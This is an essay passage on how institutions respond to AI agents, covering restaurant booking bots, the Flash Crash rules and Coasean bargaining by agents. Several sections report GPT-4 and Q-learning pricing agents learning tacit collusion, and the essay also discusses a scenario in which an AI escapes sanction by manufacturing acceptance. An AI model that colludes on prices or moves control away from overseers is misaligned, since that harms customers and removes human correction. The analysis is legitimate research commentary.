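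AI agents have since made such bots available to ordinary diners. Jackson (2026) reports in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?* that in August 2026 Resy banned an entrepreneur whose agent had checked for a table at one steakhouse "hundreds of times every hour of the day". In San Francisco, a month of tables at Julius' Castle disappeared in about 90 seconds while the journalist Jay Barmann was trying to book one. In *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, Barmann (2026) suspects bots but has no proof. A co-owner of the Golden Steer in New York says that AI bookings are the most likely to be cancelled and contain the most errors, such as a table for five when the party is two. Some customers respond to cancellation fees with multi-page, lawyerly emails demanding a refund. AI therefore also makes it harder for a restaurant to punish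 a bad booking, which lowers k.

The nearest real counterpart to phantom bookings is a case at The RealReal, a second-hand luxury retailer that lets customers hold an item for 20 minutes by putting it in their cart. Reporters at The Verge used shopping agents made by Meta to hold items for hours, so that nobody else could buy them. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Online Shopping Platforms Turn Against Third-Party AI Agents* that the company then said it would make it harder for agents to log in, fill carts and check out. The response took days and involved no legislature. Yildirim also says that a growing number of retailers welcome shopping agents. If a shop redesigns its site to suit agents, its response helps them, and the fourth condition of the proposition fails.

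The agents caused rules to change, but in all these cases the usual bodies responded with their existing powers. A restaurant set a fee, a platform enforced or tightened its terms, and a legislature passed a statute. The evidence is thin, since much of it consists of remarks by annoyed restaurateurs, but it suggests that responses are fastest where one company controls access and can shut an agent out.

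### People, organisations and other algorithms

Trivedi and colleagues sort responses into three channels. People change their habits (behavioural), organisations rewrite rules and procedures (institutional), and other AI systems adapt (algorithmic).

Their evidence on behaviour mostly concerns lost skills. People who regularly use satellite navigation form weaker mental maps, and writers pay less attention to spelling when software will correct it. They also describe a hypothetical radiology department where junior doctors learn from AI annotations and senior doctors get out of practice. The doctors confirm the AI's suggestions, and the AI learns from their confirmations.

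Trivedi and colleagues present such cases as signs of the self-undermining property. That is plausible for the hospital, where the AI's own training data get worse, but much less plausible for navigation. A driver who can't get home without the software is a better customer for it, so the response raises the firm's payoff and the firm has no commercial reason to change anything. In the invented example, *a* would be negative. Worries about gradual disempowerment start from this kind of dependence, and the self-undermining property does not protect against it.

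Organisations usually respond more slowly, but their new rules last longer. Some car insurers base premiums on data about speed and braking. Drivers change how they drive in response, so the insurers end up pricing behaviour that their own scheme helped to produce. When plagiarism-detection software arrived, universities revised their honour codes and made students submit work to it. They had to revise their policies again when AI writing tools appeared.

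Some online platforms have gone further and write their content policy in ordinary words into the instructions of a language model that moderates posts, so they can change a rule without retraining a model. Of the cases that Trivedi and colleagues collect, this one comes closest to changing how institutions evolve, because it lets platforms revise their rules faster. Whether it also changes who has influence depends on whether people still write the policy and read the complaints.

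Other algorithms can respond fastest. Engineers have studied scenarios in which many smart appliances react to the same electricity price at once, then all cut back when the price jumps, making the grid less stable. Website owners and search engines have spent decades adapting to one another's software. In markets, similar interactions between algorithms have contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010 and to prices above the competitive level.

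### Tipping into a worse pattern

A response can also outlast the agent that provoked it. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that persists because no participant would gain by being the only one to change. A Markov game with finitely many states and actions always has at least one equilibrium, but it may have several, and some may be much worse than others.

Suppose diners start making several bookings each and cancelling late whenever more than a third of other diners do so. If 30 percent do it now, the practice dies out. But if an app makes it easy and raises the share to 40 percent, soon nearly everybody does it. Deleting the app doesn't bring back single bookings, because by then a diner who makes only one loses the table.

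Trivedi and colleagues define equilibrium selection risk as the welfare lost in such a move, W(Eᵢ) − W(Eⱼ), where Eᵢ is the old equilibrium and Eⱼ the new one. If diners and restaurants together get 100 from the old pattern and 60 from the new one, the risk is 40. Despite its name, the measure gives only the size of the loss, not its probability. Random variation might eventually carry people back to a better pattern, but in some models the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of people.

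A perfectly aligned agent can cause such a loss, because the harm comes from everyone's responses and not from any single bad action. Proposition A.4 doesn't cover tipping, because its second condition rules out sudden jumps. The case for worrying about tipping therefore needs its own evidence about where real thresholds lie. In North's terms, a new habit of double-booking is a change in informal constraints. It doesn't change the bodies that write formal rules, although it may give them more to do.

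### Whether forecasting could replace taking part

Trivedi and colleagues argue that prediction can't replace participation, by which they mean joining everybody else in deciding which of the possible arrangements people will live under. An AI developer might object that a good enough system would predict everyone's responses and plan around them. Trivedi and colleagues give two reasons for their view, the limits of forecasting and the need for legitimacy, and they hold that either would be enough.

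One of the three limits on forecasting they describe is novelty. Nobody has data on how people behave around a powerful new system until it exists and people know about it. This is a good reason to expect mistakes at first, but developers can release a system in stages and learn from each stage. How much they learn depends on whether the next system arrives before people have finished adapting to the last one.

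Forecasting is also limited because each person, firm and algorithm has its own beliefs and aims, and the combinations of what they might do soon become too many to calculate. Trivedi and colleagues cite a 2009 result showing that computing an equilibrium is hard even when the game is fully specified. But such results concern the worst case, and rivals face the same difficulty. An AI can gain an advantage by forecasting better than the people and systems it deals with, even if its forecast of society is incomplete.

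The last limit is reflexivity, meaning that a forecast becomes one of the things people respond to. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this made economic forecasting impossible. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts how Herbert Simon and, in a separate paper, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani later showed that it need not. Suppose 90 people would come to a restaurant if nobody published a forecast, and a published forecast deters one person for every two it predicts. A forecast of 90 brings only 45 people, but a forecast of 60 brings 60. Such a self-consistent forecast exists as long as small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome.

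*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) strengthens this considerably. It proves that forecasters can always find, with reasonable amounts of data and computation, predictions that stay calibrated even though they influence outcomes. Calibrated means that events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. So a forecast's influence on outcomes doesn't by itself prevent it from being valid. But calibration is a modest standard, because a forecaster who gives the long-run average every day can meet a simple version of it and still be of little use for planning.

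The same work adds that calibrated forecasts are not always desirable. A hospital that predicts an illness hopes to prevent it, which would make the prediction wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) therefore distinguishes the need for accuracy from the wish to steer events. More than one forecast may also be self-consistent, meaning that it would come true if announced. If an influential forecaster announces that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure, but an announcement that the bank is sound might also come true. Whoever picks the forecast then picks the outcome for everyone, which is a problem of legitimacy even if the forecast is perfectly accurate.

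On legitimacy, Trivedi and colleagues argue that people in an open society must be able to challenge important decisions through recognised procedures, contribute information that only they have, and demand reasons. An AI that imposes its calculated result skips all of this, so people may reject the result even when it is correct. People also disagree about values, and a system with a single objective settles disagreements that a democracy deliberately leaves open. Trivedi and colleagues treat these requirements as limits on what is feasible, not preferences to trade away for efficiency.

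That is right only if ignoring them has consequences for the actor. Trivedi and colleagues do describe how this can happen: people who see an arrangement as illegitimate "resist, circumvent, or withdraw" until it stops working. Resy can punish the entrepreneur because he wants tables that Resy controls, and restaurants can punish Resy by moving to another platform. Each sanction works because its target needs something from the people imposing it. Those people must also be able to identify the target, and an operator can get around a ban by opening a new account.

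If an actor needed nothing from anyone, like the AI in *AI 2027* once it has enough robots, nobody could sanction it by withdrawing. The demand for legitimacy would then be a sound moral objection with no practical force. Less extreme actors may also escape sanction for a time. Dictators have ruled for decades without the consent of most of their subjects, although they needed soldiers and officials to obey them. Legitimacy is therefore one of the things that can make k large, but it fails as an independent barrier exactly when k is already close to zero.

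Another of Trivedi and colleagues' own arguments, that AI systems shape what people want, weakens it further. Such a system may be able to produce the acceptance it needs. The officials in *AI 2027* who rely on the AI's advice don't resist or withdraw, because they are pleased with the results. Control over decisions can therefore move to an AI while everyone involved regards the arrangement as legitimate.

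### Three objections and the replies

Trivedi and colleagues consider the objection that scale will solve the problem, as it solved image recognition and protein folding. They reply that those tasks had a fixed answer to learn. Decades of increasingly sophisticated forecasting have failed to make financial markets predictable, because traders who find a pattern trade on it until it disappears. Epidemic forecasts go wrong because people who hear them change their behaviour. An AI that models its opponents must also model how they model it, and so on, until it stops the calculation by assuming that somebody's behaviour is fixed.

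This shows that well-matched competitors, which are common in markets, limit one another. It is weaker evidence about an actor far ahead of everyone else, who can stop calculating one step later than the others and still win. Trivedi and colleagues also cite experiments in which language models retaliated unforgivingly in repeated games and failed to coordinate. Those experiments used GPT-4 and its contemporaries, so they provide little evidence about the systems of late 2026.

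Another objection, which they trace to Bostrom, is that a single well-aligned system would be safer than many competing ones, which can race, collude or deadlock. They answer that this compares an ideal single system with a realistic group of systems. A single system would still have to operate among people, institutions and other software, and if its developers had ignored how these would respond to it, the problems would appear only after release. It would also be a single point of failure, with no competitor to expose a subtle flaw in its values.

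The objection is stronger than the reply suggests, as the restaurant example shows. A single system that booked every table in San Francisco would have no rival to outbid and no reason to make phantom bookings, so the evening would go smoothly. But one company would decide who eats where, and diners who disliked its decisions would have nowhere else to go. The better argument against a single system is therefore about its power and whether anyone could correct it.

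Trivedi and colleagues reject the remaining objection, that existing institutions suffice because AI systems can follow the law like everybody else. They argue that a capable system can study the rules and find gaps faster than regulators close them. They add that outside pressure wasn't enough for earlier technologies either. Lawsuits after accidents didn't make cars safe until manufacturers built in seat belts and crumple zones, and drug companies must run clinical trials before they sell a new drug.

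The examples of cars and drugs partly support the objection. Legislatures and agencies wrote many of those design requirements using powers they already had, but they needed time, and with cars they took decades. New York's attempt to protect restaurant tables was much quicker, but it shows the same weakness. While legislators were still considering the bill, Resy described it as a ban on listing and reselling reservations without permission, but a diner whose own agent books the table isn't reselling anything. By October 2026, about two years after the state had acted, Jackson was asking whether the new AI booking apps were legal.

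## Trading and pricing algorithms, and the rules written in response

Stock exchanges have a longer and better documented history of responding to software than restaurants do. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in just over half an hour, in what traders call the Flash Crash. The programs involved were simple by 2026 standards, yet regulators are still revising one of the rules they wrote in response.

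### The Flash Crash

The trouble started in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and is traded electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the official account by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). At 2:32 p.m. New York time, on a day when prices were already volatile, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program set the rate of selling at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

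Tying sales to volume makes sense if heavy trading means that many people want to buy. That afternoon, much of the volume came from high-frequency traders dealing with one another, using programs that buy and resell within seconds. During about fifteen seconds at the worst of the crash, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to official figures reported in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The fund's program counted all of this as volume, so it could keep selling quickly into a market with few real buyers. It sold about 35,000 contracts in thirteen minutes.

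By 2:45:28 p.m., the buy orders waiting on the exchange had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the level at the start of the day. A safeguard in the exchange's software then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. Individual shares had no such common safeguard, and many kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level. Many of these were small investors' orders. By 3:08 p.m., most prices were back to normal.

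Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on both sides. They classed 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounted for about 34 percent of volume on the three days before the crash, but they never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. Together with the slower market makers, who also buy and resell during the day, they always held fewer than 6,000, far too few to absorb an order for 75,000.

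Kirilenko and colleagues' main finding is that the high-frequency traders did not behave unusually during the fall on 6 May. The relationship between changes in their holdings and changes in price, measured second by second, was not significantly different from that of the previous three days. They bought at first, then sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause as prices dropped further. On ordinary days, too, they were quick to trade just before a price change. They made 34 percent of all purchases that accepted an existing offer, but 58 percent of those among the last 100 contracts before a price rise. Nobody in the E-mini market had a duty to keep buying when others wanted to sell.

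The danger came from how the programs responded to one another, so testing each program alone would probably have missed it. But the evidence is limited to records of completed futures trades, which omit orders that traders withdrew and the shares that fell furthest. A statistical test that detects no change over thirteen minutes doesn't prove there was none. The official report relied partly on an early version of the same study, so it isn't independent confirmation.

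### How long the new rules took

| Response | Date | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute trading pauses for single shares | 10 June 2010 | 5 weeks |
| Pauses extended beyond the S&P 500 | June 2011 | 13 months |
| SEC approves price bands | 31 May 2012 | 25 months |
| SEC requires a consolidated audit trail | 11 July 2012 | 26 months |
| Price bands begin for large companies' shares | 8 April 2013 | 35 months |
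| SEC approves the plan for the audit trail | 15 November 2016 | 6½ years |
| SEC proposes to run the audit trail itself | 20 November 2026 | 16½ years |

The pauses came quickly because exchanges already knew how to stop trading. They had market-wide "circuit breakers" for severe falls, but the fall on 6 May had not been broad enough to trigger them. The SEC approved the first version for single shares, as a pilot, on 10 June 2010, according to White & Case's *SEC Approves New Exchange Rules Addressing Extraordinary Stock and Market Volatility*. The exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own regulator, had proposed it.

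It soon became clear that a single mistaken trade could halt trading in a share, because a pause began only after a trade at an extreme price. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains the replacement, which prevents trades at extreme prices. Software averages a share's price over the previous five minutes and sets a band around that average, for example 5 percent either way. If the price doesn't move back inside the band within 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. The SEC also approved lower triggers for the market-wide breakers, from falls of 10, 20 and 30 percent to 7, 13 and 20 percent, and switched them from the Dow Jones index to the broader S&P 500.

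These rules adjusted the settings of an existing system, but the audit trail was a much bigger job. The Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2026) describes its purpose as following every order across all markets from when a customer placed it until it was cancelled or completed. Such a record would have helped regulators in 2010. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) dates the final findings to 30 September, almost five months after a crash that lasted half an hour.

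The exchanges and FINRA had to build the audit trail together and agree on who would pay for it. Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC's 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) reports that a federal appeals court struck down the division of costs in July 2025, calling it arbitrary. Privacy was also in dispute. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, quotes a trade association calling the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", and the SEC has since stopped collecting personal details for it.

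The SEC now wants to repeal its 2012 rule, take over the system and fund it with money from Congress. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) says control would pass from 29 exchanges and associations to the SEC, and the public can comment until 25 January 2027. In *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT* (2026), the SEC's chairman, Atkins, expected the transition to last until late 2027.

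The delays are hard to blame on technology alone. A trading pause needs only a threshold and a timer, and exchanges had an obvious interest in preventing another crash. The audit trail needed dozens of organisations to share costs, data and control, and much of the later trouble was over those three things. Institutions can respond quickly to fast software when the remedy is cheap and already familiar, but an agreement to collect information about the software can take longer than a generation of the technology. The rules for shares also did not protect other markets, and US government bonds had a flash event on 15 October 2014.

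### Programs that learn not to undercut each other

A market crash is obvious within minutes, but customers may never notice that prices are a little too high. If two shops sell similar goods, each can usually gain customers by undercutting the other. If they set prices only once, the equilibrium is the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both shops would charge more. Separate owners can get close to the monopoly price if each expects a price cut to provoke a price war. Economists call this collusion, and it is tacit if the owners never discuss it.

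Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs could learn it by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table with an estimated value for each price in each situation. After every round it updates one entry:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit now + γ × best value available next)

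Here α sets how much weight the latest result gets, and γ is again the discount factor. Each program could choose among 15 prices and stored both firms' prices from the previous round. Its table therefore had 3,375 entries, one for each price in each of 225 possible situations. The programs began by choosing at random and experimented less and less over time. They started with no information about the market and could not communicate.

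Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and measured the result as a share of the possible gain from collusion:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The gain is measured on a scale from 0, the profit under full competition, to 1, the profit under monopoly. With two firms, it was between 0.7 and 0.9. For instance, if each firm would earn 100 under competition and 200 under monopoly, each would earn 170 to 190 using the programs. With three or four firms, the gain was smaller but still substantial.

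High prices might only mean that the programs had failed to learn to compete, so Calvano and colleagues looked at what happened when one of them cut its price. The other responded with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the old level. When the researchers gave future profits less weight, which made a later price war matter less, the gain fell from over 80 percent to 16 percent. It was also small when the programs had no memory and so could not punish a price cut. These results are good evidence that punishment kept prices high.

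The main objection is that the programs learned very slowly. With mid-range settings, they needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle. A shop that changed its price once a day would need more than 2,300 years. One that changed it every minute would still need about 19 months, and its costs and customers would change in that time. Prices started to rise much earlier, but Calvano and colleagues call the time scale an open issue. A program that sets random prices while it learns would also lose its owner money, and a rival could exploit it.

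Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that stations that adopted it raised their margins, but only where they had competitors. A working-paper version by Assad put the average increase at 9 percent. In local markets with just two stations, margins did not change if one adopted the software but rose by 28 percent if both did. If the software had only helped stations predict demand, it should have raised margins at stations without competitors too, so the pattern suggests that it weakened competition.

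However, nobody outside the companies knew which stations used the software, so Assad and colleagues inferred it from sudden changes in how a station set its prices, such as how often it changed them. They used decisions at a brand's headquarters to separate the effect of the software from local reasons for adopting it. If the brand changed its strategy in some other way at the same time, this method could mistake the effects of that change for effects of the software. The results also do not show how margins rose. The programs may have learned to avoid price wars, or stations may have bought software from the same supplier. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), by Clark and Ershov, who worked on the petrol study, describes how such a supplier could act as the hub of a cartel, with its customers as the spokes.

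Language models remove the need for long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own sales, wrote plans for its next turn and set a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation. Within 300 rounds, prices were well above the competitive level.

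Fish and colleagues then varied a few lines of the instructions, with 21 runs for each version. In the first version, they repeated that the agent should not harm profitability. In the second, they reminded it that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Both versions led to high prices, but prices were much higher under the first, with total profits close to those of a monopoly. A manager could easily write either version without thinking of collusion.

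The agents' written plans suggested a cause. Few sentences mentioned price wars, but nearly all of those that did were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected behaviour, Fish and colleagues reset runs to an earlier point, replaced an agent's plan with a warning about price wars and ran the market again. Prices were substantially higher. In one respect this is better evidence about motive than a court would normally get, because nobody can rerun a human manager's decisions after changing what the manager was thinking.

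Some of the agents charged more than a monopolist would, which reduces profit even for a perfect cartel. At least part of the overpricing was therefore a mistake that a firm might correct. The main experiment also used a model from 2023 in a simulated market with two sellers. In the August 2026 version of their work, however, Fish and colleagues report that the results hold with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and when the two firms use different pricing agents. These findings don't show whether the results would hold among many sellers, with customers who use shopping agents of their own.

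These cases also show a limit of the self-undermining property. If a rival responds by keeping its own price high, the agent's strategy becomes more profitable, and customers bear the loss.

### Competition law without an agreement

US law forbids competitors to agree on prices. The main federal statute, the Sherman Act, refers to contracts, combinations and conspiracies, so two petrol stations on opposite corners may watch each other's signs and charge the same, as long as each decides for itself. One practical reason for allowing this is that a court can order competitors to stop meeting, but it can't sensibly order a petrol station to ignore the prices across the road.

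The rule worked fairly well because people find tacit collusion difficult. Rivals misread each other, lose patience or cut prices to make a quick sale. If programs can collude reliably, customers may pay cartel prices even when no companies have agreed to fix them. Calvano and colleagues warned that this would escape a policy aimed at explicit agreements. When a language model sets prices, it is also hard to say whose intention a court should examine. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official whom Fish and colleagues quote, warned companies in 2026, "'The model did it' is not compliance." He was talking about whether a company takes its legal duties seriously, but even a company that fully understands its model may have made no agreement.

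The best-known US case is legally easier because the competitors shared a supplier, RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In October 2022 the news organisation ProPublica reported that competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their leases and often charged the rents it recommended. The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024, arguing that this exchange of data let landlords avoid competing. RealPage denied wrongdoing and said that landlords were free to reject its recommendations.

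In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement, subject to a judge's approval, with no fine or admission of guilt. RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to calculate current rents, and could train its models on such data only if it was at least a year old. The company would also accept a court-appointed monitor. It could still recommend rents based on public information, which was all that the programs in the experiments had about their rivals.

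State legislatures went further. A New York law signed in October 2025 forbids landlords to set rents on the recommendation of software that combines data from several landlords, if they know or recklessly ignore what it does. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the landlords talked to one another. RealPage sued in November to block the law, arguing that its recommendations are protected speech. California also enacted a broader law in October, AB 325, which covers every industry and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to pricing software that uses competitors' data and is used by two or more firms. The law forbids using such software as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing another firm into adopting the recommended price.

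California therefore kept the concept of an agreement, and New York set it aside only for rents. Neither law clearly covers two shops that each run their own learning program and respond to each other's public prices. Calvano and colleagues and Fish and colleagues studied this case, and to cover it lawmakers may have to replace the concept of agreement rather than broaden it.

Lawmakers could make excessive prices illegal in themselves. But the researchers could calculate the competitive price only because they had designed the market. A court would have to estimate it, and might punish a firm that charges more because its product is better. A more promising approach is to regulate the program. An inspector could put a firm's pricing agent in a simulated market, cut the rival's price and see whether the agent retaliates. Fish and colleagues' method of resetting and rerunning an agent suggests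 that this is feasible. Their results on wording suggest that it would also take a lot of work, because changing a sentence in the agent's instructions could invalidate the last inspection.

### Whether rule-making itself changed

After the Flash Crash, regulators could define the problem as a price too far from its recent average and write that definition into software. Competition authorities have no comparable number to enforce. Even so, the new state laws came three years after ProPublica's report, about as long as price bands took to reach the market after the crash. The response to pricing software was slower if measured from the 2020 warning by Calvano and colleagues. The law still doesn't cover most of the problem they described.

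In both cases, existing institutions responded through their usual procedures. Exchanges proposed rules and the SEC approved them, prosecutors sued, and legislatures passed statutes. The price bands come closest to automatic regulation because software recalculates them throughout the day, but people chose the formula and only people can change it. Trading firms and software companies lobbied and sued to protect their financial interests, as other businesses do, and none of this required AI.

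Two smaller developments do affect how later rules will be made. If the SEC takes over the audit trail, it will no longer depend on the exchanges, whose rules it approves, to run its main source of evidence about trading. That would shift influence from the industry to a public agency, though disputes about money caused this shift more than any change in the programs. California's law makes it easier to start a case, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent decisions by the firms. More disputes about pricing software should therefore reach the stage where a judge can order firms to hand over their instructions and records, and judges will have more chances to decide what counts as an agreement between programs.

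## AI agents that bargain, trade and organise themselves

An AI agent can set prices, as a pricing program does, but it can also look for suppliers, haggle, draft a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. According to an influential economic theory, the cost of these activities explains why firms exist and why many rules take the form they do. If agents made these activities almost free, both firms and rules might change.

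### Coase on firms and neighbours

In *The Nature of the Firm*, the economist Ronald Coase (1937) asked why firms exist when a businessman could buy every part and every hour of work on the market. According to Econlib's *Ronald H. Coase*, his answer was that markets are costly to use, so producing things inside a firm is often cheaper. For example, a car maker puts a welder on a salary to avoid having to bargain with the welder every morning. The firm stops growing when managing one more task inside it would cost more than buying the result from somebody else.

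In 1960 Coase extended the reasoning to disputes between neighbours. If a rancher's cattle trampled a farmer's crops, earlier economists wanted the state to make the rancher pay. Coase pointed out that the harm goes both ways, because protecting the crops means producing less meat. Galiani's *AI at Your Side* works through a version in which each steer does $100 of damage and the rancher ends up with three steers whoever holds the legal right. The rancher pays for the damage if the farmer has a right to undamaged crops, while the farmer pays for a smaller herd if the rancher has a right to let the cattle roam.

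This works only if bargaining costs nothing. Medema (2020) states a version of the result, known as the Coase theorem, that is strictly logical. If rational people can bargain for free, they will use resources efficiently whoever starts with the rights. For the outcome itself to be the same, for example three steers either way, what people would pay or accept must also, roughly, not depend on how rich they are.

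Real bargaining costs money. Suppose a bar would earn an extra $900 from an outdoor concert, and the noise would cost each of 60 neighbours $10 worth of sleep, $600 in all. The bar could pay everyone $10 and keep $300. But if finding, negotiating with and paying each neighbour takes half an hour, at $20 an hour, the bargaining costs another $600 and the bar gives up. If AI agents handle each deal for 10 cents, the bargaining costs $6, and the concert goes ahead with a gain of $294.

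Most cities handle such cases with a rule, such as no outdoor music after ten o'clock. The rule prevents some late concerts that the neighbours would gladly have accepted money to allow, and permits some early ones that do more harm than good. But it costs little to run, and until now making sixty separate ten-dollar deals would have cost more.

### Firms, markets and governments when bargaining is cheap

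In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to dramatically lower the costs of searching, communicating and writing contracts. An agent could ask every landlord in a city for a price, or start haggling in January 2026 over a holiday home for summer 2027. They also expect large shifts in what firms make themselves and what they buy.

Coase's theory doesn't predict whether agents would shift activity from firms to markets or the other way, because agents reduce both the cost of managing a firm and the cost of using a market. Suppose a company can make a part or buy it at the same production cost, but buying adds $12 in transaction costs and making it adds $9 in management costs. The company makes the part. If agents cut transaction costs to $3 and management costs to $4, it will start buying. If management costs fall to $2 instead, it will keep making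 the part and may find it worthwhile to make other things as well.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives reasons to expect AI agents to make firms bigger. People pass on information slowly, and most would rather not work, so large organisations spend a lot on meetings and supervision. Agents can exchange information almost instantly, and a firm can copy an improvement in one agent to all the others. In one model the paper describes, the economy shifts abruptly from many specialised firms to a few that operate across many industries, once the cost of keeping different skills in one firm falls far enough. On North's account, such firms would also have more bargaining power over the rules.

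Agents may also make better market rules practical. Economists have known since 1962 how to match workers with employers so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. The method requires everybody to rank all their options, which is impractical with thousands of jobs. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an agent could work out the ranking from a conversation. However, Hadfield and Koh cite a model of AI "clones" that look for partners on people's behalf. In that model, when enough characteristics matter, small errors in the clones add up, and a person does better by meeting two candidates than by letting a clone search an unlimited number.

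In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, applies Coase's ideas about bargaining to government. He proposes that everyone should have an AI agent that knows their preferences and bargains for them all day. If a family has a child with asthma, its agent would quote a high price for letting diesel trucks use the street. A delivery company's agent would then pay the residents or pick another route, while a woman in labour could drive through for free. Prices for noise, kerb space and electricity would adjust within seconds, instead of changing only after years of waiting for a council vote.

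That would change how institutions evolve. Rules would change far faster, and restrictions that nobody paid to keep would disappear. Influence would move from councillors to people willing to pay and to whoever designs the bargaining system. But Krier leaves much to ordinary politics. Courts would still enforce contracts, and the state would ban things that no price could make acceptable, such as engineered pandemics. Voters would decide whether people start with a right to make noise or a right to quiet. Some local questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, would go to an equal vote rather than the highest bidder.

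Samuel Hammond expects the state to lose much of this remaining role if it adapts slowly. In his scenario for the United States, from *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts in the early 2030s and push more disputes into private arbitration. Regulators can't keep track of the economy, so consumers rely on private platforms to check that food and workplaces are safe. After 2040, many cities reincorporate as company towns.

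Hammond's precedent is ride-sharing. By his figures, taxis' share of such trips in New York fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years, and control over the market passed from a public commission to private platforms that rate their drivers and riders. That describes the first few years well, but the same commission licenses drivers for Uber and Lyft, and in 2018 the city capped the number of their vehicles and set minimum pay. The platforms wrote the rules while regulation lagged, so Hammond's forecast depends on technology repeatedly moving faster than governments can respond.

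### What cheap bargaining leaves unsolved

If a bar needs every neighbour's agreement to hold a concert, any one of them can hold out for more money. Krier suggests a bargaining club, in which each neighbour privately enters the lowest sum they would accept and software makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to the bar. He argues that exaggerating gains nothing, since everyone is paid the same amount, and may cause the deal to fail.

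Neighbours can still gain by exaggerating, however fast the software works. A common price that satisfies everyone has to match the highest sum anyone entered. Suppose 59 neighbours would accept $10 and the last one $12. If he tells the truth, everyone gets $12. If he enters $15, everyone gets $15, and the bar may still agree to pay the total of $900. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a general result of this kind in 1983. When a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether a trade is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

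Krier also suggests taxing people on the price they claim, and making those who veto a project compensate everyone who loses from the veto. Either might work, but a determined holdout wouldn't agree to it, so a legislature would have to impose it. The bargaining system would therefore still depend on existing political institutions when bargaining fails.

Some transaction costs are useful. When writing a job application took an evening, sending one showed that the applicant wanted the job. As a reader commented on Krier's essay at the Cosmos Institute, AI now makes it trivial to send customised résumés in bulk, which makes it harder to match applicants with jobs. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to bring costs back deliberately, for example by charging for each post. Cloudflare, which manages website traffic, already lets site owners charge AI systems for collecting their pages. If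 institutions adopt such fees widely, the fees will replace part of the effort that agents remove.

The economist Kevin Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, a comment on Hadfield and Koh, argues that agents will have much less effect than they could, perhaps for many years. He lists five things a company must achieve before an agent is useful. It must explain the task and make sure that the agent really tries to do it. Bryan considers these two technical problems and assumes for the sake of argument that they are solved. The agent must also get good results when it deals with other agents, obtain information from people who may prefer to hide it, and have permission from partners, customers and regulators.

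If a car maker's agent negotiates a 20,000-page contract with a supplier and a person has to sign it, it is unclear whether that person is liable for terms that nobody could read. The supplier also needs a way to know that the agent really represents the car maker. Workers whose careers depend on the choice of supplier will also try to influence the agent. Bryan notes that in mid-2025 agents could complete tasks that take a person about two hours, and that this figure was doubling every seven months. At that rate it would reach about twelve hours by the end of 2026, but the question of liability would remain open. In the concert example, the city's noise rule would still forbid the music even if the bar's agent paid all 60 neighbours.

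Bryan's argument is about when institutions will change, and he expects new ones to develop, as they did for the corporation. His argument is weaker for businesses that start out with agents, because they have no old departments to reorganise. But these businesses still need customers and courts, and many need a licence.

Even if agents become common, people with better ones may get better deals. Krier replies that the technology will become cheap, that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and that governments could give poor people vouchers for agents. The comparison with phones is poor because a negotiator's results depend on the opponent, while a phone works just as well if somebody else has a better one. Hadfield and Koh cite bargaining experiments that found "large disparities" in the deals different AI agents obtained. Another reader at the Cosmos Institute adds that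 agents may differ in intelligence more than people do.

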